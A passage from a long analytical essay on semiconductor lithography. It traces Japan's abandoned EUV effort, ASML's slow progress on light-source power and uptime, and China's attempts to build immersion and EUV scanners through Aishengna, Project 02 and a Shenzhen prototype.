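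The programme started far behind its American and German competitors. In 2003 EUVA's source produced 0.6 watts, according to Sigurdson, while Cymer reported nearly 60 watts and Xtreme Technologies about 45. A commercial machine would need at least 110 watts. EUVA aimed to reach 4 watts by March 2004, and expected its members to have early factory machines in 2007 and production machines by the end of 2009.

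The gap in 2003 was probably smaller than it looked, because sources that did well in a laboratory did much worse inside a scanner. Japan caught up. Laser Focus World's *EUVA consortium develops 104 Watt LPP light source for EUV lithography* reports that EUVA later announced 104 watts from a source that fired a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of tin. Mizoguchi (2025), in *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source*, gives only about 50 watts by the end of the programme, possibly under more demanding conditions, but says this was a world record. Mizoguchi, who worked on Gigaphoton's sources, also credits the Japanese team with inventing the weak first laser pulse that ASML's machines now use.

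Nikon also had a complete machine, the EUV1. *Nikon EUVL development progress update* (Miura, Murakami and colleagues, 2009) reports that it had printed lines 32 nanometres wide across a full wafer by March 2009. That was about three years after ASML delivered its first prototypes.

Canon gave up on EUV in 2009, and Nikon in 2011. EUVA's public funding ran out in March 2011. Mizoguchi explains that ASML was by then taking much of the market for ordinary deep ultraviolet machines, and the Japanese companies could not keep paying for a product so far from sale. Nikon had also spent years on a rival technology that projected the pattern with electrons, which it abandoned only in 2005. ASML had dropped its own version in 2001.

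Immersion gave Nikon another reason to stop work on EUV, because chipmakers could keep printing smaller features with it by exposing each layer several times. In Nikon's *The Future of 450 mm and EUV Highlighted at LithoVision*, a company manager called immersion the primary solution for customers' needs. That judgement was reasonable, since chipmakers relied on immersion for several more years, but ASML won most of the immersion market as well. Nikon sold no immersion scanners in its 2026 financial year, according to *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026).

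Gigaphoton kept developing its light source, partly with public money from METI. By 2017 its pilot model had run at 113 watts for 134 hours without a break (Mizoguchi, Saitou and Yamazaki, 2017, *Development Status of High Power EUV Light Source Development*). The light source eventually reached 330 watts, more than the 250 that ASML's machines used when chipmakers began volume production. But Nikon and Canon no longer made EUV machines, so no company was left in Japan to build it into a scanner, and ASML had its own source. Without a customer, Gigaphoton closed the development site in 2022 and gave the laser to Kyushu University.

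### ASML's years without enough light

ASML delivered its first two prototypes in 2006, to the research centre imec in Belgium and to a college in Albany, New York. EXTATIC had planned the first exposures for the end of 2003. MEDEA+'s *Project Result T403* claimed that Europe was now six to twelve months ahead of Japan and expected the industry to need its first production machines by 2009. Chipmakers used the prototypes at both centres to develop masks, resists and processes. In 2008 the Albany college made the first EUV test chips.

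In April 2002 Intel placed the industry's first order for an early factory machine, with delivery due in the second half of 2005, according to ASML (2002). ASML did not ship its first pre-production model, the NXE:3100, until 2010, when one went to a Samsung research facility. The NXE:3100 cost $120 million, whereas ASML and Nikon had quoted prices of $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001.

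ASML shipped six of these machines, five with sources from Cymer and one with a source from Xtreme. *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) gives their design target as 60 wafers an hour at 100 watts. Mizoguchi's history shows how long the sources took to reach the power that factories needed.

| Year | Source power (watts) | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 10 (design value) | ASML's first prototypes |
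| 2012 | 7–10 | NXE:3100, designed for 100 |
| 2015 | 40–80 | Runs of about a week at TSMC and Intel |
| 2016 | Over 100 | ASML's next generation of machines |
| 2018 | 250 | Stable operation, as volume production began |

Mizoguchi estimates that a machine needs at least 250 watts to print 100 wafers an hour. On that basis, 10 watts is enough for about four wafers an hour. Chipmakers could use such a slow machine for research, but they could not test whether it would withstand factory use, because printing so few wafers puts little strain on its mirrors, its stages or the customer's masks.

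In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers to invest. Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each. Only around a quarter of the total was for research, and most of the rest bought shares in ASML. Some of Intel's money was meant to speed up development of machines for larger, 450-millimetre wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Plows $4.1 billion Into Next-Gen Chip Production*.

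Later that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, which was struggling to pay for its work on EUV, and completed the purchase in 2013. ASML never bought Zeiss, but Cymer's light source was delaying the whole machine. Owning Cymer let ASML decide how much to spend on the source and which compromises to make between the source and the scanner, and it put the engineers on both sides under one employer. The German company Trumpf supplied the powerful laser.

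ASML shipped its first production model in 2013. Samsung and TSMC began selling products with EUV-printed chips in 2019, 18 years after the American prototype and 13 years after ASML's prototype.

### What the engineers did in those years

Much of the early work was making a familiar machine run in a vacuum. ASML already knew how to build wafer stages, sensors and the robots that handle wafers and masks, but its existing versions worked in air, so its engineers had to adapt nearly all of them. They also had to keep the mask clean without the usual protective cover, because the covers then available absorbed too much EUV light.

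They also had to make the machine more accurate. ASML specified an overlay of 7 nanometres for the prototypes and 4.5 for the NXE:3100, which is still five times that of today's NXE:3800E. Some improvements went into machines that customers were already using. Imec, for example, made light sensors to ASML's design that improved the NXE:3100's overlay and its control over the width of printed lines.

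The light source is the clearest example of why a stronger component was not enough. Each exploding droplet throws out tin and fast particles that damage the mirror collecting the light. ASML's machines pass hydrogen through the chamber to slow the particles and remove the tin, but a more powerful source makes this harder. Engineers cut the mirror's loss of reflectivity from about 0.6% per billion pulses in 2015 to 0.1% by 2020. They also cut the time needed to replace a mirror from 50 hours to about seven.

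By a rough calculation that ignores all other failures, these two improvements would have raised uptime from 65% to 99%. At 50,000 pulses a second, a source fires a billion pulses in about five and a half hours, so a mirror at the 2015 rate would lose 10% of its reflectivity in 3.9 days. If the chipmaker replaced it at that point, the machine would run for 93 hours and then stand idle for 50. At the 2020 rate, the mirror would last 23 days and take seven hours to replace. Either improvement alone would have given an uptime of 92 or 93%.

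Making the mirror last longer depends on plasma physics and gas flow, while replacing it quickly depends on how the rest of the machine fits around it. A source laboratory working alone would probably concentrate on the mirror's lifetime, because it would never have to stop a production line to change one. ASML had to work on both, because its customers lost money whenever a machine was idle. The engineers also learned to refill the tin supply while the source was running, without letting it cool first. Even so, Mizoguchi reports that average uptime has only recently passed 90%, while chipmakers expect 99.7% from older kinds of scanner.

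### Why only ASML finished

Public research can integrate a complete machine as well as produce components. Sandia did so with the Test Stand, five years before ASML. The American laboratories then handed over their results and moved on, whereas ASML built one machine after another with many of the same partners, delivered each to customers and used what went wrong to design the next.

Committed buyers mattered a great deal, but Nikon had them too. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep it working on EUV, and in 2007 Nikon expected to ship its first two machines to Intel and a Japanese consortium. The largest investment in ASML came only after Nikon had dropped out of EUV. By then chipmakers that wanted EUV had no other supplier, whereas GCA's customers could buy from a rival. The investors, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, also received shares in ASML, so they would profit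 if it succeeded. They may have invested partly because ASML had persisted, and their money cannot explain how ASML kept going until 2012.

American licensing policy helped ASML too. A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding Japanese suppliers had prevented "a robust competitive environment" for EUV. Without the exclusion, Nikon might have started from the Test Stand's technology in the late 1990s, and EUVA's 0.6 watts in 2003 suggests how far behind Japan was. But Nikon had a working prototype by 2009, and Gigaphoton later produced enough light. The exclusion probably delayed Japan by several years but didn't make the machine impossible to build.

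Money seems a better explanation for why Nikon stopped. The repeated delays favoured whichever company could fund the longest wait, which was ASML because its sales of older machines were growing. If EUV had been ready in 2005, as Intel hoped, Nikon and perhaps Canon would still have been competing. ASML was therefore lucky in the timing, but its success with immersion scanners, which paid for the wait, was not mainly luck.

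Of the three consortia, EUVA came closest to being state-directed. METI could have kept Nikon's EUV team together by continuing to fund it after 2011, but finding the team a Japanese customer would have been much harder. Toshiba, NEC, Fujitsu and Renesas were not the first to use EUV in production, and Mizoguchi says Japan adopted the technology about ten years late. The new chipmaker Rapidus installed a production scanner bought from ASML in December 2024.

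## China's immersion scanner

Rapidus could buy an EUV scanner from ASML, but American export controls bar Chinese chipmakers from buying one. Dutch controls also restrict their access to some of ASML's more advanced immersion machines. China has spent nearly two decades trying to build an immersion scanner of its own. In July 2026 news organisations reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started producing one. The company planned to make about five in 2026, compared with roughly 130 from ASML, and 20 in 2027.

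The company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, took in teams from two developers, so it is a fairly direct test of whether a state can create an integrator by moving people under one employer.

### What a 28-nanometre machine has to do

Both developers were working on a machine for 28-nanometre chips. The number labels a generation of chips, and the narrowest wiring on one is really about 45 nanometres wide. The width of the finest repeating lines that a scanner can print in one exposure is

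R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer, and k₁ depends on the factory's process but cannot fall below 0.25. A dry machine, with air between lens and wafer, reaches an NA of about 0.93. With 193-nanometre light, its limit is therefore about 52 nanometres, too coarse for a 28-nanometre chip. Water raises the NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres.

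Chipmakers can use the same machine for 7-nanometre chips if they expose each critical layer several times, but this requires much better overlay. Suppose a factory prints every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another, aiming for gaps of 20 nanometres. If the second exposure lands 4 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nanometres. Each extra exposure also takes more scanner time. A machine good enough for 28-nanometre chips may therefore be too inaccurate or too slow for 7-nanometre ones.

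### Project 02

The Chinese government funded lithography research in its five-year plan for 2001 to 2005, and in 2008 it began Project 02, a much larger programme for chipmaking equipment. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was supposed to turn this research into complete machines. In *'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부* ("Dissecting the DUV Ecosystem That Leads to Aishengna"), the Korean journalist Bae (2026) calls SMEE practically the only Chinese developer of commercial lithography machines. SMEE has supplied machines for 90-nanometre chips, which do not need immersion.

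Bae also lists the organisations that specialise in the main parts.

| Part | Organisation |
| --- | --- |
| Light source | RSLaser, which makes 193- and 248-nanometre lasers |
| Optics | Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Changchun and Shanghai |
| Wafer stage | U-Precision, which a Tsinghua University research team founded |
| Complete machine | SMEE, and later the start-up Yuliangsheng |

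Nobody has confirmed that RSLaser or U-Precision supplies the machine now in production. Bae names no maker for the immersion system, which has to hold a thin layer of water under the lens while the stage moves the wafer rapidly beneath it. Bubbles or stray droplets can spoil the pattern, and a change in the water's temperature alters how it bends the light. The system's maker therefore has to work closely with the makers of the lens and the stage.

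SMEE's progress on the 28-nanometre machine is hard to establish because the company discloses little. heise's *Lithography systems* cites earlier reports that SMEE's machines had been available since the end of 2023. But in a February 2026 article, leading Chinese chip executives wrote only that SMEE's immersion machine had "entered the process testing stage", according to a translation in user nl's thread *Build China's ASML* on the SemiWiki forum. If both are right, SMEE had a machine by the end of 2023 but was still trying to make it work in a production process more than two years later.

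Accounts of a trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026 also conflict. Bae reports that SMEE showed its immersion scanner, the SSA800. An unnamed visitor's account in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on the Sino Defence Forum, says that SMEE displayed a model of a dry machine and refused to discuss immersion. In a Korean newspaper interview translated in the same thread, an SMEE employee at the fair said that the company was already selling a scanner with an argon fluoride laser. Dry and immersion machines both use that laser, so the remark does not show which kind SMEE was selling. Forum posts are weak evidence, but Bae does not say whether the SSA800 was running or was only a model.

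### How Tsinghua developed the wafer stage

The wafer stage is the best-documented part of the Chinese effort. *Breakthrough path of high-end equipment manufacturing driven by independent innovation* (Zhu, 2025) describes how Tsinghua and U-Precision developed it. Zhu, a Tsinghua professor who specialises in such stages, has reason to present the work favourably, but the account usefully includes some failures.

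ASML introduced a scanner with two wafer stages in 2001. The Tsinghua team applied for China's first patent on a two-stage design in 2003, skipping the earlier single-stage machines. By 2008 it had built a small experimental version that used linear motors and air bearings. ASML had meanwhile moved on to stages that float above a flat motor, and the team realised that its older design would be out of date by the time it was perfected. When Project 02 began, the team switched to the flat motor despite having little experience with it, and eventually built China's first two-stage prototype of that kind.

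The programme also overruled the team at least once. For one scanner, the engineers planned to measure the stage's position with laser interferometers, which they already understood. Chipmakers wanted a newer method in which sensors read fine lines on a flat grating. They insisted on it at meetings the programme organised, and the team adopted it. This was probably easier than ELDO's quarrels with France because the team had been studying gratings since 2010. Still, Project 02 could sometimes make a component maker do harder work for the sake of the machine. Zhu credits this decision to the users and the programme rather than the company building the scanner. ASML, as the integrator, would normally make such a choice itself.

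Some parts had no Chinese supplier. Japanese companies had long controlled the technology for a ceramic that hardly expands when heated, so the team developed a substitute with Chinese manufacturers. A foreign supplier was badly late with the mirrors used to measure the stage's position. Four Chinese companies tried to make them, and three succeeded. The flat motor needed special coils in quantities too small to interest any manufacturer, so the team worked out how to make them, built the production equipment and gave it to a partner company. Central money is useful for this kind of work because the market for these necessary parts is tiny.

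The most relevant evidence on reliability in continuous use comes from a dry scanner. The stage team, the scanner's builder and a chipmaker's process engineers tested it on a production line and fixed several hundred problems. Uptime rose from less than 50% to more than 90%, which Zhu describes as close to the best international level. Zhu uses the stage as the example and does not make clear whether the figure covers the stage alone or the whole scanner. If it covers only the stage, the scanner's uptime was probably lower. At 90% uptime, a machine is down about 33 times as long as at the 99.7% that chipmakers expect from mature scanners.

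Even so, the improvement shows that Chinese engineers can find and fix faults in a factory when a chipmaker lets them in. Zhu says chipmakers are usually reluctant to do so. Chinese component makers avoid Chinese materials, Chinese equipment makers avoid Chinese components, and chipmakers avoid Chinese equipment. Each choice can be sensible for the company, since the foreign product has a track record and the Chinese one does not, but Chinese products cannot build a record unless companies use them. Zhu also complains that the state spreads its money too thinly and that many of the industry's leading people leave for internet companies.

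### The executives' appeal

In February 2026 the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* published *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which called for a national effort to fix these problems. One of its thirteen authors, Wang Yangyuan, co-founded SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The others included the heads of the memory maker YMTC, the equipment maker Naura and the chip-design software company Empyrean, along with professors at Peking and Tsinghua universities.

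Wang and colleagues blame wasteful competition on the industry's "small scale, dispersion, and weakness". Tom's Hardware applies this description to equipment makers, but the abstract of their article applies it to the whole chip industry. TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026) gives their figures: more than 100 developers of chip-design software, about 3,600 chip designers and over 180 makers of wafer-processing equipment. The last group makes many kinds of machine besides scanners, so its size is weak evidence of how divided the lithography effort was. SMEE and Yuliangsheng are better evidence, because both were developing an immersion scanner for the same few customers.

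The authors also complain that suppliers and customers have no good way to share the cost of trials and mistakes. A chipmaker that tests a Chinese scanner may spoil wafers and lose production time, while most of the benefit of a better machine goes to its builder and other chipmakers. The authors want arrangements that make failed trials acceptable, and a public facility where companies can test new equipment, parts and materials. According to heise, they also recommend mergers.

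Their passage on integration, parts of which Reuters reporters Pan and Chen translated, concerns EUV. The authors say that different Chinese institutions have made breakthroughs in light sources, wafer stages and optics, but that China has to combine these into a complete system during the 2026–2030 five-year plan. They ask how to establish a Chinese ASML that can allocate money and people centrally. They say the organisations being integrated will have to get past concern for their own "fame and fortune".

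This describes well what went wrong in ELDO and the Soviet computer programmes, where institutes and ministries protected their own work. But the article also describes ASML as "merely serving as the integrator" of 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, which makes the job sound easier than it is. ASML decides what those suppliers have to achieve and can tell which of them has caused a fault. If officials read the article as a call for an office to collect finished parts and distribute money, they would repeat ELDO's mistake.

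Some of the executives behind the appeal would also benefit from their own proposals. Naura, for example, would be an obvious company to lead mergers among equipment makers. Their criticism is still credible, because it is awkward for people who helped build the industry to say publicly that national efforts have too rarely led to practical action. The state-run China Daily also covered the appeal, in Ma's *Leading executives call for Chinese tech self-sufficiency plan* (2026), so the government evidently tolerated it.

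### Aishengna

When the executives asked for a Chinese ASML, a candidate, Aishengna, was already two and a half years old. Two state-owned shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, set it up in August 2023 and committed 7 billion yuan in registered capital. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) puts this at about $1.03 billion, which is about seven times what Sematech spent on lithography in five years, before adjusting for inflation. The company has no website and has published nothing about its work.

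In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed equipment maker SiCarrier. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that most of the machine's parts were Chinese but some came from abroad. *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*, 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article, compares the machine with the NXT:1950i, which ASML brought out in 2008, and suggests that factories might use the Chinese machine for 28-nanometre chips by 2027.

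On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna in a report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Its single unnamed source said that Aishengna had incorporated teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Company and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address, which supports the source's claim about Yuliangsheng.

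The merger should mean that China's few engineers with experience of complete scanners no longer have to solve the same problems separately. Aishengna also employs both teams, whereas Japan's VLSI laboratory borrowed its staff, so in principle Aishengna can settle disagreements between the teams without asking a ministry.

But a merger can leave old disagreements in place, as happened at EADS with the A380. SMEE and Yuliangsheng had each developed a machine, and Aishengna presumably has to choose one design or combine them. Combining them would be risky, because a stage designed around one lens and control system may not suit another. Reuters does not report which design Aishengna is making or who has the final say. Bae describes the company as a control tower that connects the government, investors, institutes, equipment makers and chipmakers, which could mean either an integrator with design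 authority or a coordinating office.

SMEE also still exists as a separate company with its own machines, so Aishengna has not brought all of China's scanner engineers together.

### What the first machines can prove

The Information expected the first machines to go to SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT during 2026. It called this mass production, but five machines a year is about 4% of ASML's 130, and the 20 planned for 2027 would be about 15%. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) more cautiously describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". According to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), ASML has 98.7% of the market, so Aishengna has almost no other suppliers to compete with.

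Reports conflict on whether any machines have reached customers. Reuters described deliveries as still to come, and its source said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five and that chip factories were testing them, reportedly with guidance from experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet. If so, Aishengna had met its full-year target by July, which seems early for a company that had only just begun production. DIGITIMES may have reported planned deliveries as completed, or Reuters' source may have been out of date. Both accounts indicate that testing was unfinished, and no overlay, throughput or uptime figures from the factories appear to have been published since.

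Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out at the time that making a handful of machines is different from making machines fit for high-volume manufacturing. Having few machines also gives engineers fewer chances to find faults. A fault that stops each machine once in 1,000 days on average would occur about twice a year across five machines running daily, about seven times across 20, and about 47 times across 130. Engineers who have seen a fault only twice may be unable to tell whether they have fixed it. With five machines spread over three companies, some may have only one and no other of the same kind to compare it with. Those companies would also learn little about how well layers line up when a wafer moves between two Chinese scanners.

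The three buyers have good reason to help, because successful Chinese machines would protect them if Western governments tightened export restrictions or stopped ASML from servicing the scanners they already have. But they also have production targets. SMIC is working around the clock to expand its output of 14-nanometre and even 7-nanometre chips, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, and it will not want to use an unproven scanner on its most valuable production lines. China still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, and Chinese chipmakers were buying large numbers of the less advanced machines. The three buyers are therefore in a similar position to Sematech's members, except that they could lose access to their preferred foreign supplier at any time.

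The state could order SMIC to install the machines, as Soviet planners assigned computers to users. This would give Aishengna sales and some feedback, but SMIC could use the machines only on unimportant layers, where faults would do little damage and engineers would learn less from them. Selling 20 machines a year at ASML's price of about €50 million each would bring in about €1 billion, so Aishengna could begin to fund development from sales if its customers valued the machines at close to that price.

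### SMEE's 90% claim

In November 2026 SMEE showed a new generation of lithography machines and claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end systems, which print circuits on the wafer, came from Chinese suppliers (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The claim excludes SMEE's machines for packaging finished chips. It covers the front-end systems as a group, with no separate figure for an immersion scanner, and does not apply to the machine made by Aishengna, a different company.

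The claim is plausible for SMEE's older dry machines, given what Zhu describes. It would be much more impressive for an immersion scanner. Even then, the percentage can be misleading, because a scanner with 90% Chinese parts can't run without the other 10%. The percentage also depends on what SMEE counts as a key component. Factories need foreign supplies for more than the scanner, since Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for immersion lithography resist (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

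### How much credit the merger deserves

SMEE and Yuliangsheng each had an immersion machine in testing before anyone reported that Aishengna had taken in their teams. Reuters does not say when the engineers moved, so the merger's contribution is hard to judge. Aishengna may have turned two struggling prototypes into one product, or simply started manufacturing a machine that Yuliangsheng had nearly finished. Either way, Project 02 deserves some of the credit, because it spent many years developing parts and suppliers that a company founded in 2023 could not have developed in time.

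The Chinese effort has therefore passed the stage at which Europa failed, since components from several organisations now form a machine that its owners consider worth producing. Aishengna is an integrator in the fuller sense only if it can trace faults across many suppliers' components when the machines break down, make those suppliers change their designs, and use the lessons in the next batch. Repeat orders would be good evidence that it can, especially from a chipmaker still free to buy an older ASML scanner.

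## China's extreme ultraviolet programme

China's immersion scanner has reached limited production, but its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is still in a laboratory. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. By December it was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

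All of this rests on unnamed sources, and most of the details of the prototype come from two people. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to Reuters. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, dismissed the report as a sign of Western unease but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory existed. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said on the record in October 2026 that Chinese teams were developing EUV equipment and that China still relied on deep ultraviolet machines. His statement confirms that the programme exists, but not that the Shenzhen machine works.

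### ASML's engineers and ASML's parts

The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The engineers tried and failed to match that size, then made the machine many times larger to get more power. The extra size will probably make precision harder, because a longer frame expands and contracts more when its temperature changes.

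Former ASML engineers built the machine. Many had recently retired and were born in China. One recruit received an identity card with a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Since 2019 China has offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) to semiconductor experts working abroad. Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers.

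The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through companies that hide the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and deep ultraviolet machines. A camera over each desk records the work, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus.

Disassembling a part is a sensible way to learn how it fits together, but it does not show which of the part's dimensions matter to the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's aligner and missed its most important feature. The ASML veterans can explain much of what the graduates find, which is probably why the sources considered the veterans indispensable.

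Salvaged parts also limit what an integrator can do. If a mirror and a stage disturb each other, ASML can ask Zeiss to change the mirror. Engineers in Shenzhen cannot ask for changes to a second-hand part, so they have to adapt the rest of the machine to it. Salvage may provide enough parts for one prototype, but not for dozens of identical machines.

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that a complete EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied, as Gore-Langton reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML supplied a list of its EUV machines showing 314 running, 26 retired and none in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The list covers whole machines, so it does not contradict Reuters' account of salvaged parts.

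The prototype had still produced no chips as of August 2026, according to the headline of *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). This is not especially slow, since about two years passed between ASML's first prototypes and the first EUV test chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, likens the Shenzhen machine to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. The comparison may overstate the Shenzhen machine's progress, because ASML's suppliers could make more of the same parts and outside research centres were already using ASML's machines.

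The 2028 target is also more modest than it may seem. Reuters' sources spoke only of working chips from the prototype, while heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* describes 2028 as the date when chipmakers would start producing with EUV. For ASML, 11 years passed between the first test chips and the first products on sale.

### Whether Huawei can overrule anyone

State media identify Ding Xuexiang, head of the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, as the leader of China's semiconductor strategy. The government runs the EUV project as part of this strategy, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers. One of Reuters' sources said Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress.

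The best description of Huawei's role concerns deep ultraviolet machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times interview in which Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said Huawei was "playing a project management role" and that the work needed a central power to bring thousands of suppliers and customers together.

Huawei has more influence than most project managers. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that its investment company, Habo, has put money into the laser maker RSLaser and into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics. Huawei also tests a Chinese scanner on its own production lines and helps suppliers get their machines into SMIC's factories. Because it also designs chips, it can judge a machine by its results, which a ministry would find difficult.

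It also works with SiCarrier, a state-backed equipment maker founded in Shenzhen in 2021. Nikkei reports that Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng ultimately want to build an EUV machine together. Yuliangsheng began as part of SiCarrier. Huawei denies that SiCarrier is an affiliate, so it is hard to tell which of these companies could give orders to the others.

Chinese media gave a different account in March 2025, summarised by Asia Times. They said Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, and that Huawei and SiCarrier were coordinating more than 3,000 researchers. In this account, the Harbin Institute of Technology was responsible for the light source, an institute in Changchun for the optics, and SMEE for integrating the machine. Reuters credits the former ASML engineers and does not mention SMEE. The reports may describe two machines, or one of the reports may be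 wrong.

On present evidence, Huawei is a powerful coordinator, but its authority over the EUV machine's design is unproven, because no published account describes it overruling a major partner on it. Huawei can probably impose changes on companies that depend on its money or orders. But the Changchun institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a serious dispute about the mirrors might have to go up to the Party commission, much as Soviet disputes over chips went to ministers.

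### What secrecy does to integration

One of Reuters' sources said of Huawei's semiconductor teams, "They don't know what the other teams work on." Some employees sleep on site during the working week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones.

Specialists at ASML do not understand the whole machine either. The company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. But ASML's systems engineers can talk to both groups. When the source's laser heats a wafer, for example, the source team may see only the laser's higher power and the stage team only the worse overlay. Somebody has to be allowed to see both sets of data. If only a few senior managers can, they have to notice every such connection themselves.

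Much architectural knowledge consists of knowing whom to ask, and aliases also make that harder to learn. A graduate who doesn't know a colleague's real name or career may never learn that the colleague spent ten years on ASML's stages. The veterans have an advantage because they recognised one another. Reuters describes isolation inside Huawei, however, and engineers in the Shenzhen laboratory may talk more freely. Secrecy probably does the most damage between the laboratory and its suppliers, who may have to make a part without knowing what surrounds it.

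### Competing light sources

Tom's Hardware Italia (2025) reports that the Shenzhen prototype uses laser-produced plasma, the same tin-droplet method as ASML's machines. All About Industries relays a claim that Huawei's test machine instead uses an electrical discharge. This discrepancy is another reason to suspect that the reports have mixed up two machines.

Several Chinese groups are developing EUV light sources. Lin Nan, who led work on light sources at ASML, returned to China in 2021 and set up a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. The team uses a solid-state laser instead of ASML's carbon dioxide laser. One Chinese columnist suggests this is partly because Chinese industry already makes many solid-state lasers and the route avoids some patents. The team reported turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of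 5.5%.

The team's laser produced pulses of up to 600 millijoules. At 3.42% efficiency, a pulse of that energy would yield about 20 millijoules of EUV light. At 50,000 pulses a second, the source would generate about 1,000 watts, before losses on the way to the scanner. But its laser would need an average power of 30 kilowatts, and the source would have to hit every droplet and clear away the tin each time. Good efficiency in single pulses is useful physics, but it is little evidence that a source can run in a factory.

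At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's team vaporises tin with a laser and passes a high-voltage current through the vapour. Chinese media report that this light source produces about 100 watts. Analysts cited by Asia Times say the method is cheaper than ASML's but hard to scale up. Companies usually use it to inspect masks.

Tsinghua University is working on a particle accelerator, a ring like Oxford Instruments' synchrotron but with the electrons packed into tighter bunches. It has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. An accelerator is so large that a chipmaker would have to plan a factory around it.

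China is developing several types of light source at once, as Japan did in EUVA. But the choice of source affects the rest of the machine, because the illuminator has to match the angle and shape of the light, and a machine with a plasma source needs protection against tin. Someone eventually has to choose one source and disappoint the institutes working on the others. ASML made such a choice when it went ahead without the synchrotron.

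### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that came out of a Tsinghua plasma laboratory in 2024, showed a prototype laser-produced plasma source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports an output of more than 15 watts and 90% Chinese components, and says the company needs three to five more years to bring it to market. ASML's current sources produce about 600 watts, or 40 times as much.

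Chipmakers expected a 250-watt source to print 125 wafers an hour, according to CDRinfo, so a 15-watt source would print seven or eight. Running nonstop, it would print about 180 wafers a day, fewer than ASML's NXE:3800E prints in an hour. This comparison assumes that Langdao Silex measured its light where it would enter the scanner, as ASML does. If it measured closer to the plasma, the real gap is wider.

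Fifteen watts is still more than the 7 to 10 watts that ASML's first pre-production machines produced in 2012. ASML then took about six years to reach a stable 250 watts, with its sources already in use in customers' scanners. It would be remarkable for Langdao Silex to do the same in three to five years without a scanner of its own.

Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability as a major obstacle alongside power. Stability matters because each point on the wafer needs the right total dose of light. Suppose it receives 1,000 pulses that vary randomly in energy by 10%. Most of the variation cancels out, and the dose varies by only

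10% / √1,000 ≈ 0.3%

If the light source drifts and every pulse is 3% too weak, the dose is 3% too low, and the printed lines come out the wrong width. Gigaphoton kept its prototype's energy stable to 0.5% on average during a 24-hour run at 108 watts, according to *Gigaphoton EUV Scanner Operates Stably for 24 Hours*.

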